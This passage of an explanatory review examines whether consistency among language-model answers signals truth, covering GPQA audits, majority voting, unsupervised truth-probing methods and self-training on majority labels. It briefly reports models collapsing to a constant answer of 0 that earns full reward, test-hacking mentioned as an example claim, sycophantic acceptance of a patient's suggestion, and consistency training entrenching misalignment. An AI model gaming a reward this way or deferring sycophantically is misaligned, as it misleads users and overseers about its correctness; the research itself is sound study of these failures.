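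The data have unusual weaknesses. The samples came from a course assignment in which 53 students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code. Nobody recorded which version of each model they used, or when. Ding later repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions, using recorded versions from April 2025. Agreement was again higher for GPT-4.1 than for mini (89 percent against 82 percent), and both were right on 48 percent of the questions. The sample was too small to confirm that agreement was again a poorer guide to accuracy for the larger model.

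GPT-4.1 is also an old model. As a rough check on newer ones, Ding asked three Claude models from Anthropic the same 48 questions ten times each. Opus 4.7, the most advanced of the three, gave the same answer at least eight times out of ten on 88 percent of the questions, and 36 percent of those answers were wrong. For the mid-range Sonnet 4.6, 20 percent of the answers that met the same threshold were wrong.

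These error rates look too high. Opus 4.7 got only 58 percent of the questions right, whereas the small model Qwen3-8B got 63 percent on the full GPQA Diamond set, according to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026). Ding's 48 questions may be unusually hard, or some of the listed answers may be wrong. Ding mentions one question whose listed answer is B, although GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models chose D. If D is correct, the audit counts four right answers as confident errors.

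How often a model's consistent answers are wrong also depends on how often it is wrong overall. Bahuguna describes a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered finance questions, each reworded in several ways, and got about nine in ten right. Sixty percent of the errors came on questions where at least 80 percent of the answers agreed, but those errors were only about 6 percent of all answers. If nearly all the right answers were just as consistent, a consistent answer would have been wrong about one time in 16, which is less bad than Ding's result.

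### Changing the order of the options

Some of the agreement in Ding's audit came from the position of the options rather than the science. When Ding shuffled the four options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer stayed the same in content on only 35 percent of them, and GPT-4.1's on 56 percent. Both models chose option D only about 15 percent of the time, regardless of its content.

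Fifty samples with the options in one order can't reveal a preference like this, because it affects every sample in the same way. Shuffling the options makes the answers differ, which anyone can see without knowing the right answer. But shuffling reveals only errors that depend on the order. If a model has learned a false fact about chemistry, it will probably choose that fact wherever it appears in the list.

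### Votes that lower accuracy

Bahuguna asked how often taking a vote among a model's repeated answers makes a wrong answer more likely. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each GPQA Diamond question at least 64 times. Bahuguna compared the accuracy of a single answer with that of a vote among 64.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
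| Average accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy of a vote among 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average, because the gains per question were larger than the losses. Suppose that on six questions out of ten, a single sample is right 20 percent of the time and a vote is never right. On the other four, a single sample is right 55 percent of the time and a vote 92 percent. Voting then raises average accuracy from 34 to 37 percent.

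The high share of harmed questions is also roughly what we would expect from models this weak. When the most common answer is wrong, a large vote will almost always return it, while a single sample would sometimes be right by luck. The vote still gets more questions right overall, so it is the better choice for someone with many questions to answer. But a strong majority is not a good reason to trust an answer. When at least 75 percent of Qwen's answers to a question agreed, the majority was right only 52.5 percent of the time. For Llama it was right 28.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than when under half the answers agreed, though Llama was barely better than chance on these questions.

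Bahuguna tried a rule for deciding which questions need a full vote. It drew eight samples and accepted the most common answer if at least 75 percent of them agreed. Otherwise, it held the full vote. The rule used 63 percent as many samples as always holding the full vote for Qwen, and 71 percent as many for Llama, but it was no more accurate.

Bahuguna also compared the probability Qwen gave its final answer with that of the next most likely option. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the final answer was typically hundreds of millions of times more probable. Bahuguna infers that the answer is already fixed by the time the model finishes its reasoning, and that the last step only records it. The probability at that step therefore shows very little about whether the reasoning was good. This result comes from one model, and Bahuguna added it after a workshop had reviewed and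 accepted the original paper.

### When the model reasons first

Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which might make their errors less uniform. This is hard to test by comparing models, because models that reason usually differ from others in size and training too. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, which has a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off without changing anything else about the model. The main comparison used two sizes of Qwen3 on five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem.

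Althoubi measured how similar the wrong answers were with a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to a problem, picked at random, are the same. If n of the samples are wrong, and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, then

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 7, and two of a model's eight samples give that answer. If four of the others give 12 and two give 15, the index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or about 0.47, and 12 wins the vote. If all six wrong answers are different, the index is zero and 7 wins with two votes, even though the model is no more accurate than in the first case.

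The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the smaller model's index was 0.51 with reasoning and 0.38 without. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the index would be higher with reasoning in all ten only about once in a thousand times. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because they reuse two models and five sets of problems.

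Another possible explanation is that a model makes fewer mistakes when it reasons, so the problems it still gets wrong may be the ones with an especially tempting wrong answer. To test this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes had produced at least two wrong answers. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems, but the other nine still supported the same conclusion. Reasoning seems to remove more of a model's careless, varying errors than its recurring ones.

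This should make voting less useful, but on MATH-500 it removed about a quarter of the remaining errors both in models that reasoned and in models that didn't. Althoubi also tested four other models, which made four of each kind. Voting raised the reasoning models' accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on average and the others' by 3.5 points. The reasoning models had less to gain because they were already right about 95 percent of the time or more.

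Voting held up because the right answer wins whenever more than half the samples are right, no matter how the wrong ones are distributed. Averaged over the ten comparisons, fewer than half of Qwen3's samples were right on 37 percent of problems with reasoning off and 14 percent with reasoning on. So reasoning makes samples more likely to agree on a wrong answer when a problem is hard, but it leaves far fewer hard problems. On problems where a minority of samples were right, voting found the right answer 10 percent of the time for the reasoning models and 14 percent for the others, although that difference could be due to chance.

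Althoubi suggests that this explains why agreement failed as a guide in Bahuguna's study. But neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model, so their wrong answers must have coincided for some other reason, perhaps because GPQA's writers designed its wrong options to be plausible.

### What agreement is good for

Agreement is a better guide to accuracy when some questions are easy for the model and others are hard. On MATH-500, its detection score for separating Qwen3-8B's right answers from its wrong ones was 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without. On GPQA, the score was about 0.74 in both modes. For a model that is right 63 percent of the time, a score of 0.74 corresponds to a rank correlation of roughly 0.4, which is not far above what Ding found on the same benchmark, so the two audits' results are closer than their conclusions.

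There is also no obviously better signal than agreement. In a test on 50 GPQA questions, Ding found that agreement predicted correctness about as well as asking GPT-4.1 mini to state its confidence. Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to confident samples, across eight models and five benchmarks. None beat a plain vote by more than chance would explain, mainly because the weighted vote nearly always picked the same answer.

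The best-supported use of agreement is to decide when to stop sampling. Ding simulated a rule that stopped once the answers reached a consensus. The rule used about 20 samples per question instead of 50, and the error rate stayed at 60 percent. It works even though most of the answers are wrong, because it only has to predict what the remaining answers would be, which is what agreement measures.

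Using agreement to decide which questions need a better model is riskier. Ding simulated a system that passed questions with low agreement to the next larger version of GPT-4.1. At best it got 36 percent right, while using GPT-4.1 mini for everything got 40 percent. The largest model was no more accurate than mini on these questions, so using it added cost without improving accuracy. The method might have worked if the larger model had been more accurate.

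### Reviewing its own work

Developers often have a model check what it has just written. For example, it may write a code change and then review it, or draft medical advice and then look for missing warnings. If the model misunderstands something, the misunderstanding may affect both the draft and the review, even though reviewing is a different task from drafting and so seems more demanding than answering the same question again.

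In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured whether models apply a concept the same way when they write and when they judge. They ran twelve tests on ten models, using 491 concepts. In one test, a model changes a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the new question. If it picks any other option, its answer is inconsistent with its edit.

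The researchers corrected each score for chance, as kappa does for psychiatrists' ratings, because some tests are easier to pass by luck. When models wrote an example of a concept, they later accepted it as valid 94 percent of the time, a corrected score of about 0.9. When models had to support a right answer with an incomplete reason, they later called the reason incomplete only 46 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

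A low score doesn't always mean the review was bad. In one example, GPT-5 was asked to give an incomplete reason for diagnosing a bone condition in a girl's knee. Its explanation mentioned her age, her sports injury and where the knee was tender, but not the imaging result. On review, it did not judge the explanation incomplete. If a doctor would agree, then GPT-5 didn't follow the instruction to write an incomplete explanation, but its review was correct.

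Conversely, a high score doesn't always mean the review was good. In all four tests about reasons, for instance, the consistent verdict is "yes", so a model that answered "yes" to every question would get full marks on them. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not separated this tendency from real consistency.

### Are consistent models more dangerous?

If two models are equally accurate on a benchmark, it seems sensible to choose the more consistent one. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested this idea against 215 physician-confirmed mistakes that models had made in simulated conversations with patients. In one conversation, a patient with heart disease described chest tightness and wondered if it was anxiety. The model discussed anxiety at length and advised seeking emergency care only if certain symptoms appeared. The physicians thought urgent safety advice should have come first.

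The researchers knew which of these mistakes each model repeated in a similar conversation. They grouped the mistakes under 49 medical concepts, such as triage and seizures. They then asked whether a model's consistency on a concept predicted how many of the related mistakes it made, after allowing for its score on medical exam questions about that concept.

More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. According to the fitted equation, if one model repeated 50 percent of them, a model with the same exam results and a consistency score 0.2 higher would repeat about 56 percent. A gap of 0.2 is about one standard deviation of the scores, so the difference in mistakes is noticeable but modest.

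The analysis used 440 pairs of a model and a concept, but the link comes from differences between models, and there were very few models. One of the original ten, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, became unavailable during the study, and nine seem to have remained, since 440 pairs over 49 concepts is about nine models per concept. At least four of the nine came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, so there may be fewer than nine independent cases.

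A link this strong would arise by chance less than once in a million times if the calculation allows only for similarities between results on the same concept. The probability rises to about 4 in 100 if the calculation also allows for similarities between results from the same model. That method is unreliable with so few models, and a common correction for small numbers would raise the probability to about 7 in 100.

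The result also depends heavily on the test about incomplete reasons. Without that test, the link was about 45 percent weaker, and chance could easily explain it. Mancoridis and Hitzig think the test matters because many of the medical mistakes are omissions, such as a missing safety warning. But a model scores well on it by noticing that a reason is incomplete, which ought to help it avoid omissions. A general tendency to say "yes" might explain the result better, because it would raise a model's score on this test and might also make the model too ready to accept a patient's suggestion that chest tightness is only anxiety.

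The study covers only nine models, so almost any other difference between them could also be responsible, including their age, how much they write or how their makers trained them. It is good evidence against assuming that a more consistent model is safer, but much weaker evidence that consistency makes a model dangerous. Mancoridis and Hitzig don't claim to have shown a causal effect.

Across concepts within each model, the link between consistency and accuracy almost disappeared. A model did not clearly make more or fewer mistakes on the concepts where it was most consistent, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate link in either direction. A hospital that already uses one of these models therefore couldn't use the model's consistency scores to decide which advice a doctor needs to check.

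## Whether logical links between statements can reveal which are true

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time will pass any test that only repeats the question, but it may fail a test that includes a related question, because it may answer that one correctly and contradict itself. Unexpected questions about a restaurant exposed pairs of liars similarly. Some researchers use logical links like these to grade models, and others hope to use them to find out which statements are true without an answer key.

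### Betting against a forecaster

Forecasts are hard to grade because nobody knows the answers yet. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) therefore test whether a model's forecasts are logically consistent with one another. For example, they ask separately for the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't, which should add up to 100 percent.

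Suppose a model gives 50 percent to a candidate winning an election and 60 percent to her not winning. A bettor could sell two tickets to someone who had to trade at those prices, one for 50 cents that pays $1 if she wins and one for 60 cents that pays $1 if she doesn't. The bettor collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whether or not she wins, so he gains 10 cents.

Paleka and colleagues imagine a market in which prices move as the bettor trades, which makes his gain smaller. If the model gives p to the event and q to its negation, the most he can be sure of gaining is

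−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For forecasts of 50 and 60 percent, this is −2 ln(√0.20 + √0.30), or about 0.01. He gets it by trading until the prices reach about 45 and 55 percent. Forecasts of 89 and 1 percent also add up to ten points away from 100, but they give him about 0.057 because the formula weights errors near certainty more heavily.

A pair of forecasts fails the check if the sure gain is 0.01 or more. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed on 58 percent of the pairs made from real questions on forecasting websites.

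Paleka and colleagues used ten such rules, including one about conditional probability. If a model gives a party a 40 percent chance of winning, and a tax cut a 50 percent chance if that party wins, it should give a 20 percent chance to both happening. They compared how badly each forecaster (a model with a particular way of prompting it) broke the rules with its Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, on questions whose answers were known by then. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

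| Rule | 242 questions from forecasting websites | 1,000 questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

On the news questions, forecasters that followed the negation rule more closely tended to be less accurate. The conditional rule was a much better guide to accuracy on both sets of questions. One reason may be that a forecaster can satisfy the negation rule by answering 50 percent to everything, but this breaks the conditional rule, which would then require a 25 percent chance (half of 50 percent) that both events happen.

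Part of the link is probably due to more capable models being both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, and the ten rules together predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam did. The comparison covered few forecasters and excluded any that did worse than always answering 50 percent.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by replacing them with the prices that would remain after the bettor's trades. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules they enforced, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules. The finding is compatible with de Finetti's result that some coherent forecast always beats an incoherent one, because that result applies to the forecasts taken together. Changing 50 and 60 percent to 45 and 55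 lowers the combined Brier penalty by 0.005 whatever happens, but if the candidate wins, the forecast that she would win is less accurate than before.

Only the election result can decide between forecasts of 45 and 55 percent and equally consistent ones of 90 and 10.

### A map of America in a mirror

A set of answers about geography can be perfectly consistent and completely wrong. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked models about the relative positions of pairs of American states. They then estimated the share of answers that would have to change for all of them to fit on one map. For GPT-4o, the share was no more than 2 percent for either east-west or north-south positions, and the map rebuilt from its answers looked much like the real one. For the small model Qwen2-7B, the share was 74 percent for east-west positions, and the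 rebuilt map looked almost random. The researchers judged the maps by eye and did not score them for accuracy.

Many of the models made mistakes with the negative numbers that mark western longitudes. A model that always ignored the minus signs would put Los Angeles (−118 degrees) east of New York (−74 degrees) and reverse all the other pairs too. Its map would be a mirror image of America, and its answers about east and west would never contradict each other. To correct the map, someone would need at least one fact from outside it, such as which of the two cities is further east.

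### Two opposite sets of answers

The same problem arises in contrast-consistent search, a well-known attempt to find out what a language model represents as true, regardless of its output. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the method in "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" (2022). They reasoned that if a model contains knowledge, that knowledge should obey simple rules of logic.

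The method writes each question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run both versions through the model and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They then adjust for the average difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions, so that the word itself matters less. Finally, they train a probe, a small classifier that turns the activations for each version into a number between 0 and 1. If p(x⁺) is the probe's number for the "Yes" version and p(x⁻) its number for the "No" version, training tries to minimise the total over all questions of

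[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The left-hand term is zero if the two numbers add up to 1. The right-hand term penalises a probe that gives 0.5 to both. The formula doesn't use the right answer.

Two questions are enough to show what this allows. Cats are mammals, and spiders are not insects.

| Probe | Are cats mammals? (Yes, No) | Are spiders insects? (Yes, No) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
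| Right about both | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Wrong about both | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Yes to both | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| No to both | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Undecided | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |

Swapping every "true" and "false" turns the first row into the second and leaves the loss at zero. This is the simplest form of the alternative systems objection. Denying every belief is enough to produce a rival here, unlike in the patient's case, because the formula requires only that the probe never accept both a statement and its negation.

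Burns and colleagues used labelled answers to choose between the two directions. If a probe matched the labels less than half the time, they reversed all its outputs. This takes very little outside information, a single choice for a whole dataset, but the method can't distinguish truth from falsehood without it. Reversing the outputs doesn't help with the probe that answers yes to both, because that probe is right half the time in either direction.

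### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the problem extends beyond mirror images. A probe can get zero loss by tracking any feature that is either present or absent in each question, such as whether the question contains the letter q. Let h be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and suppose the probe gives h to the "Yes" version and 1 − h to the "No" version. The left-hand term is then (h − h)² = 0, and the right-hand term is 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. Since h can be 0 or 1 for each question, 100 questions have 2¹⁰⁰ sets of answers with zero loss.

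They extended the proof to probes that are less than certain, using a slightly corrected version of the formula. For any probe and any desired set of answers, another probe has the same loss and gives those answers. This second probe is the same as the original, except that both of the original's numbers are subtracted from 1 on every question where its answer differs from the desired one.

These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. A real probe is a simple classifier and can detect only features that are fairly easy to separate in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which features probes find in practice.

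The researchers tested the probes on the language model Chinchilla, using positive and negative film reviews. With ordinary prompts, the probes classified the reviews well. They then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50 percent, no better than guessing, and many of the probes instead predicted the added word perfectly.

In a less artificial test, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The probes predicted her opinion well and the review's tone badly. In a third test, the prompt described Alice's general attitude without giving her opinion of each text. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes learned her opinion. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

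Alice's opinions and the patient's both satisfy the consistency rule as well as the truth does. Labels can show which end of a feature to call "true", but the feature itself depends on what the prompt and the model's training have made prominent.

The consistency rule may have contributed little to the method's early success. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most, without applying the rule. Farquhar and colleagues cite an estimate that it is about 97 or 98 percent as effective as the method.

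### Labels that predict one another

Farquhar and colleagues expected more sophisticated methods to have similar problems. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to avoid these problems by requiring much more than agreement between a statement and its negation. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a set of labels that a model can predict from one another.

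The method uses a pretrained model, which has been trained to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. The model receives a list of statements labelled "True" or "False" with one label hidden, and the method records the probability the model gives that label. Repeating this for every label and adding the logarithms of the probabilities gives a total that Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability.

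One of their illustrations includes the claims that honesty is more harmless than lying, and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests that check it. With invented probabilities, the scores might be:

| Honesty | Correct code | Probability of each label, given the other | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.9, 0.9 | −0.21 |
| False | False | 0.8, 0.8 | −0.45 |
| True | False | 0.2, 0.1 | −3.91 |

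The mixed labels do badly because they follow no pattern the model recognises. The reversed labels do nearly as well as the correct ones. The correct ones have an advantage here because the model was trained on a great deal of human writing, in which people usually call honesty harmless. Contrast-consistent search lacked this outside information.

High mutual predictability is also easy to get by giving every statement the same label. To prevent this, the method adds simple constraints. For example, two different answers to one maths problem can't both be right, and if response A is better than B, B can't be better than A. The full score is the mutual predictability times a weight, initially 50, minus the number of contradictions.

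Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few statements, usually eight.
2. It picks a statement, which may already have a label, and gives it the label the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the one with the highest score.
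4. It keeps the change if the full score has risen. If the score has fallen, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often after a large fall or late in the search.

It then repeats steps 2 to 4. Accepting some bad changes helps the search escape a poor set of labels that no single change would improve. Even when Wen and colleagues started with every label wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

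They then trained Llama models on the resulting labels and measured the models' accuracy on new examples:

| Task | Trained on the method's labels | Trained on reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this claim true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% |

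The reference labels for the last task were one person's judgment of each pair, so beating them is less surprising than it sounds. Five human judges were right only 60 percent of the time on the blog posts. Wen and colleagues could not check whether Llama's training data had included the benchmarks.

They also used the method to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as a version trained on Anthropic's own human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower ones for maths and coding. The scores came from another model trained to rate responses, so they measure how well the assistants met that model's criteria.

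Without the constraints, the method did only moderately worse on common misconceptions, but when comparing responses it almost always gave every pair the same label.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that the method was bound to fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and had the method label which of two poems was better by that standard. It did no better than chance. The preference is coherent, but nothing in the task description or the model's training suggests it. The method can find a concept only if that concept is already salient to the model, meaning that the model readily uses it to sort the examples.

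### Where the answers come from

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains the success of such methods in these terms. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability a pretrained model gives the whole set, a measure closely related to mutual predictability. Searching for the most coherent set uses no labels, but the model's earlier training supplies information about which answers go together. The paper proves that a guarantee of accuracy is strongest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that produces the right answers. If the model's probabilities are wrong, coherence will favour the wrong set.

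Even when a model's expectations are good, the most coherent set of answers isn't necessarily the one with the most right answers. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a model estimates which sauces a person uses on burgers and fries. It gives a 30 percent probability to mayonnaise on both, and divides the other 70 percent equally among the four combinations of mustard or something else on burgers with ketchup or something else on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination and therefore the most coherent. But answering "mustard" for burgers and "ketchup" for fries gets 0.7 answers right on average, compared with 0.6 for answering "mayonnaise" twice.

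Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when another feature is more salient than truth. In one experiment, the task was to choose the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem, and the prompt stated that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods became more than 10 percentage points less accurate. Extra punctuation reduced the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points.

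Another experiment used political claims from a fact-checking website. The researchers asked whether each claim was accurate, but nearly every method produced labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. The same list can be labeled coherently by party or by truth, and asking about accuracy was usually not enough to make the methods label by truth.

Canavan and colleagues tested a substitute for internal coherence maximisation that needs less computation. It repeatedly gives a model its own labels as examples, and they chose it because earlier work had found that it produces labels of similar accuracy. This method also sorted the political claims by leaning, but on a set of comments from a news site it followed the prompt better than the others did. The results are therefore a good reason to distrust internal coherence maximisation on such tasks, but they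 don't prove that it fails on them.

People most need these methods for questions that nobody can answer reliably. Canavan and colleagues point out that, for those questions, people would have no labels to show that a method had found the wrong feature.

### A coherent set for each party

In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) use internal coherence maximisation to produce rival systems deliberately. They tell a model to answer survey questions as a Democrat, a Republican or a typical person from a particular country would, and the method looks for the most coherent answers for each. They then give a model these answers as examples and ask it to predict the group's opinions on new questions.

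Predictions based on the method's labels matched the most common survey answer 81.9 percent of the time for American political groups and 71.7 percent for countries. Predictions that used real survey answers as examples matched 81.0 and 71.2 percent of the time. Here the outside information is the name of the group. The method can give a Democrat's answers or a Republican's, and nothing in it favours either.

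The researchers also changed some of the labels at random, keeping the number that matched the survey the same but making the labels less consistent with each other. Predictions became about eight percentage points less accurate, and for countries they were no better than with no examples. Wen and colleagues had found the same in their own tasks. Mahbub and colleagues conclude that coherence matters more than the accuracy of individual labels. This makes sense if the examples are meant to show the model a pattern to continue, since scattered mistakes obscure the pattern. But "accurate" in this study means faithful to a group's opinions, so the study can't show that coherent opinions are more likely to be true.

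The method also needs a model that has learned something about the group. Labels for Nigeria and Russia did not significantly improve the model's predictions compared with giving it no examples, and labels for Brazil made them worse. For groups that are rare in the training data, Mahbub and colleagues recommend asking people, starting with the questions on which the model's predictions are least certain. Choosing questions this way worked better than collecting the same number of answers to arbitrary questions.

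*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that training a model to be more consistent sometimes suppresses behaviour its developers don't want and sometimes amplifies it, depending on the kind of failure that the training makes consistent.

### Rewarding the majority answer

A vote among a model's answers can also serve as a training signal. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), by Shafayat and colleagues, describes a procedure in which a model answers each problem several times and the most common answer becomes the label. Training rewards answers that match the label, which makes the model more likely to produce them. As the model changes, its new answers determine new labels.

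On a single problem, this training can only strengthen the answer the model already prefers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the probability of the most common answer approaches 100 percent as training continues, whether right or wrong. If a model answers 12 in six samples out of ten and 7 in the other four, it will eventually answer 12 almost every time, even if 7 is correct.

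Real training has gone better than this suggests. A method called TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) trains a model on unlabelled test questions, using the model's own majority answers as the labels. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, report that it raised the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 answers from 66.4 to 85.2 percent on a set of 500 maths problems. After training, the model's single answers were more accurate on average than its majority vote had been before. Strengthening the old majorities could not have produced this gain, so training must have changed some of them from wrong to right.

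Wilson and colleagues say this happens because all the problems change the same model. Each training step combines the adjustments from a large batch of problems, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1 percent of the resulting change in the model's answer to that problem. If wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel out.

Suppose each problem pushes 1 unit towards better answers, and 40 percent of problems also have a wrong label that pushes 5 units in some other direction. Pushes in unrelated directions add up like the steps of a random walk, so their total grows only with the square root of their number.

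| Problems in the batch | Push towards better answers | Push from wrong labels in unrelated directions | Push from wrong labels in one shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | About 32 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | About 316 | 20,000 |

A larger batch makes wrong labels almost harmless if their errors are unrelated, but no batch is large enough to correct for errors that all push in the same direction.

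To check this, Wilson and colleagues compared the adjustments that majority labels and true labels would produce from the same answers. In five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the two adjustments pointed in the same direction on average, within the margin of error. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, but the combined adjustment would still have made right answers more likely on 82 percent of them.

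They also reversed up to 30 percent of the true labels at random, which did not change the average direction. The direction was lost when they reversed the same share by applying one rule to every problem, choosing the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones. The random errors were scatter, while the rule introduced a bias. Training on majority answers can likewise correct a model's scattered mistakes, but not a misconception that affects many problems in the same way.

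These measurements cover the direction of individual steps at several points in training. They don't show that training on the two kinds of label gives the same final result, and in the researchers' own runs, true labels produced more accurate majority votes by the end.

Longer training on majority answers can also make models collapse after they first improve. Wilson and colleagues cite Shafayat and colleagues among those who saw this. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 steps of training on science questions. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model's reasoning correctly arrived at 68.4 grams of sucrose. It also reached the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. Both times the model gave 0 as its final answer, and it received the full reward because all its other samples also gave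 0.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes the same kind of collapse, in which a model learns to put a wrong but consistent answer in its final-answer box. The model scored about the same on coding and general-knowledge tests before and after the collapse, perhaps because its reasoning remained largely intact.

Answering 0 to every question is equivalent to giving every statement the same label, which Wen and colleagues used constraints to prevent. But not every constraint rules out such answers. If the amount of water in the sugar question doubles, the answer should double too, and 0 meets this constraint because twice 0 is still 0.

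The outside information in this kind of training comes mostly from what the model learned beforehand. That earlier learning has to be good enough that the model's errors aren't all biased the same way. People also need some answers known to be true to decide when to stop training. They can't use the reward to detect a collapse, because it is highest when every sample agrees.

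## Agreement between models, and between a chatbot and its user

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, asking it again won't expose the mistake, but asking a different model might. How much a second model helps depends on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. The findings of two audits already described seem to conflict on this point.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

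Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample. A larger model from another family, Llama3.1-70B, consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6 percent of them. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the graduate-level science questions and found much more overlap:

| Claude model | Questions it and GPT-4.1 both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
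|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The chance figures allow for each model's habits, such as avoiding option D. The numbers are small, and the result for Opus could be due to chance. All four models got six of the questions wrong, including the one whose listed answer is doubtful.

The two studies calculate overlap differently. Suppose one model gets 100 questions wrong and repeats the same wrong answer each time a given question is asked. A second model gets 70 of them right. On 20 of the other 30, its most common answer matches the first model's, and on 10 of those 20 it gives that answer in every sample. Tan and colleagues' measure counts those 10 out of all 100 questions, an overlap of 10 percent. Ding's counts the 20 out of the 30 questions both models got wrong, an overlap of 67 percent.

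Ding's figures imply that GPT-4.1 got roughly 24 of the 46 questions wrong. Haiku and Sonnet each repeated 10 of those errors, or about 42 percent, and Opus repeated 6, or about 25 percent. These rates are still well above Tan and colleagues' 9.6 percent, but Tan and colleagues counted an error as shared only if the second model also made it consistently. Their second model was also five times the size of the first, so it could probably answer many of the questions that the first got wrong. Their questions were open-ended, while Ding's offered only three wrong options. Two unrelated models would hardly ever give the same wrong answer to an open question by accident, so 9.6 percent may be far more than chance would produce.

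A second opinion from another model is more informative when that model repeats fewer of the first model's errors. Suppose the first model's consistent answers are right 80 percent of the time, and the second model agrees with 90 percent of the right ones. If the second model also repeats 10 percent of the wrong ones, its agreement raises the probability that an answer is right from 80 to 97 percent. If it repeats 40 percent of them, the probability rises to 90 percent.

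*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and four-option questions, they did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99.8 percent of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so a user could easily have taken them for independent sources.

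Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those similarities. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, and on one of those questions all 37 chose the same wrong option out of nine.

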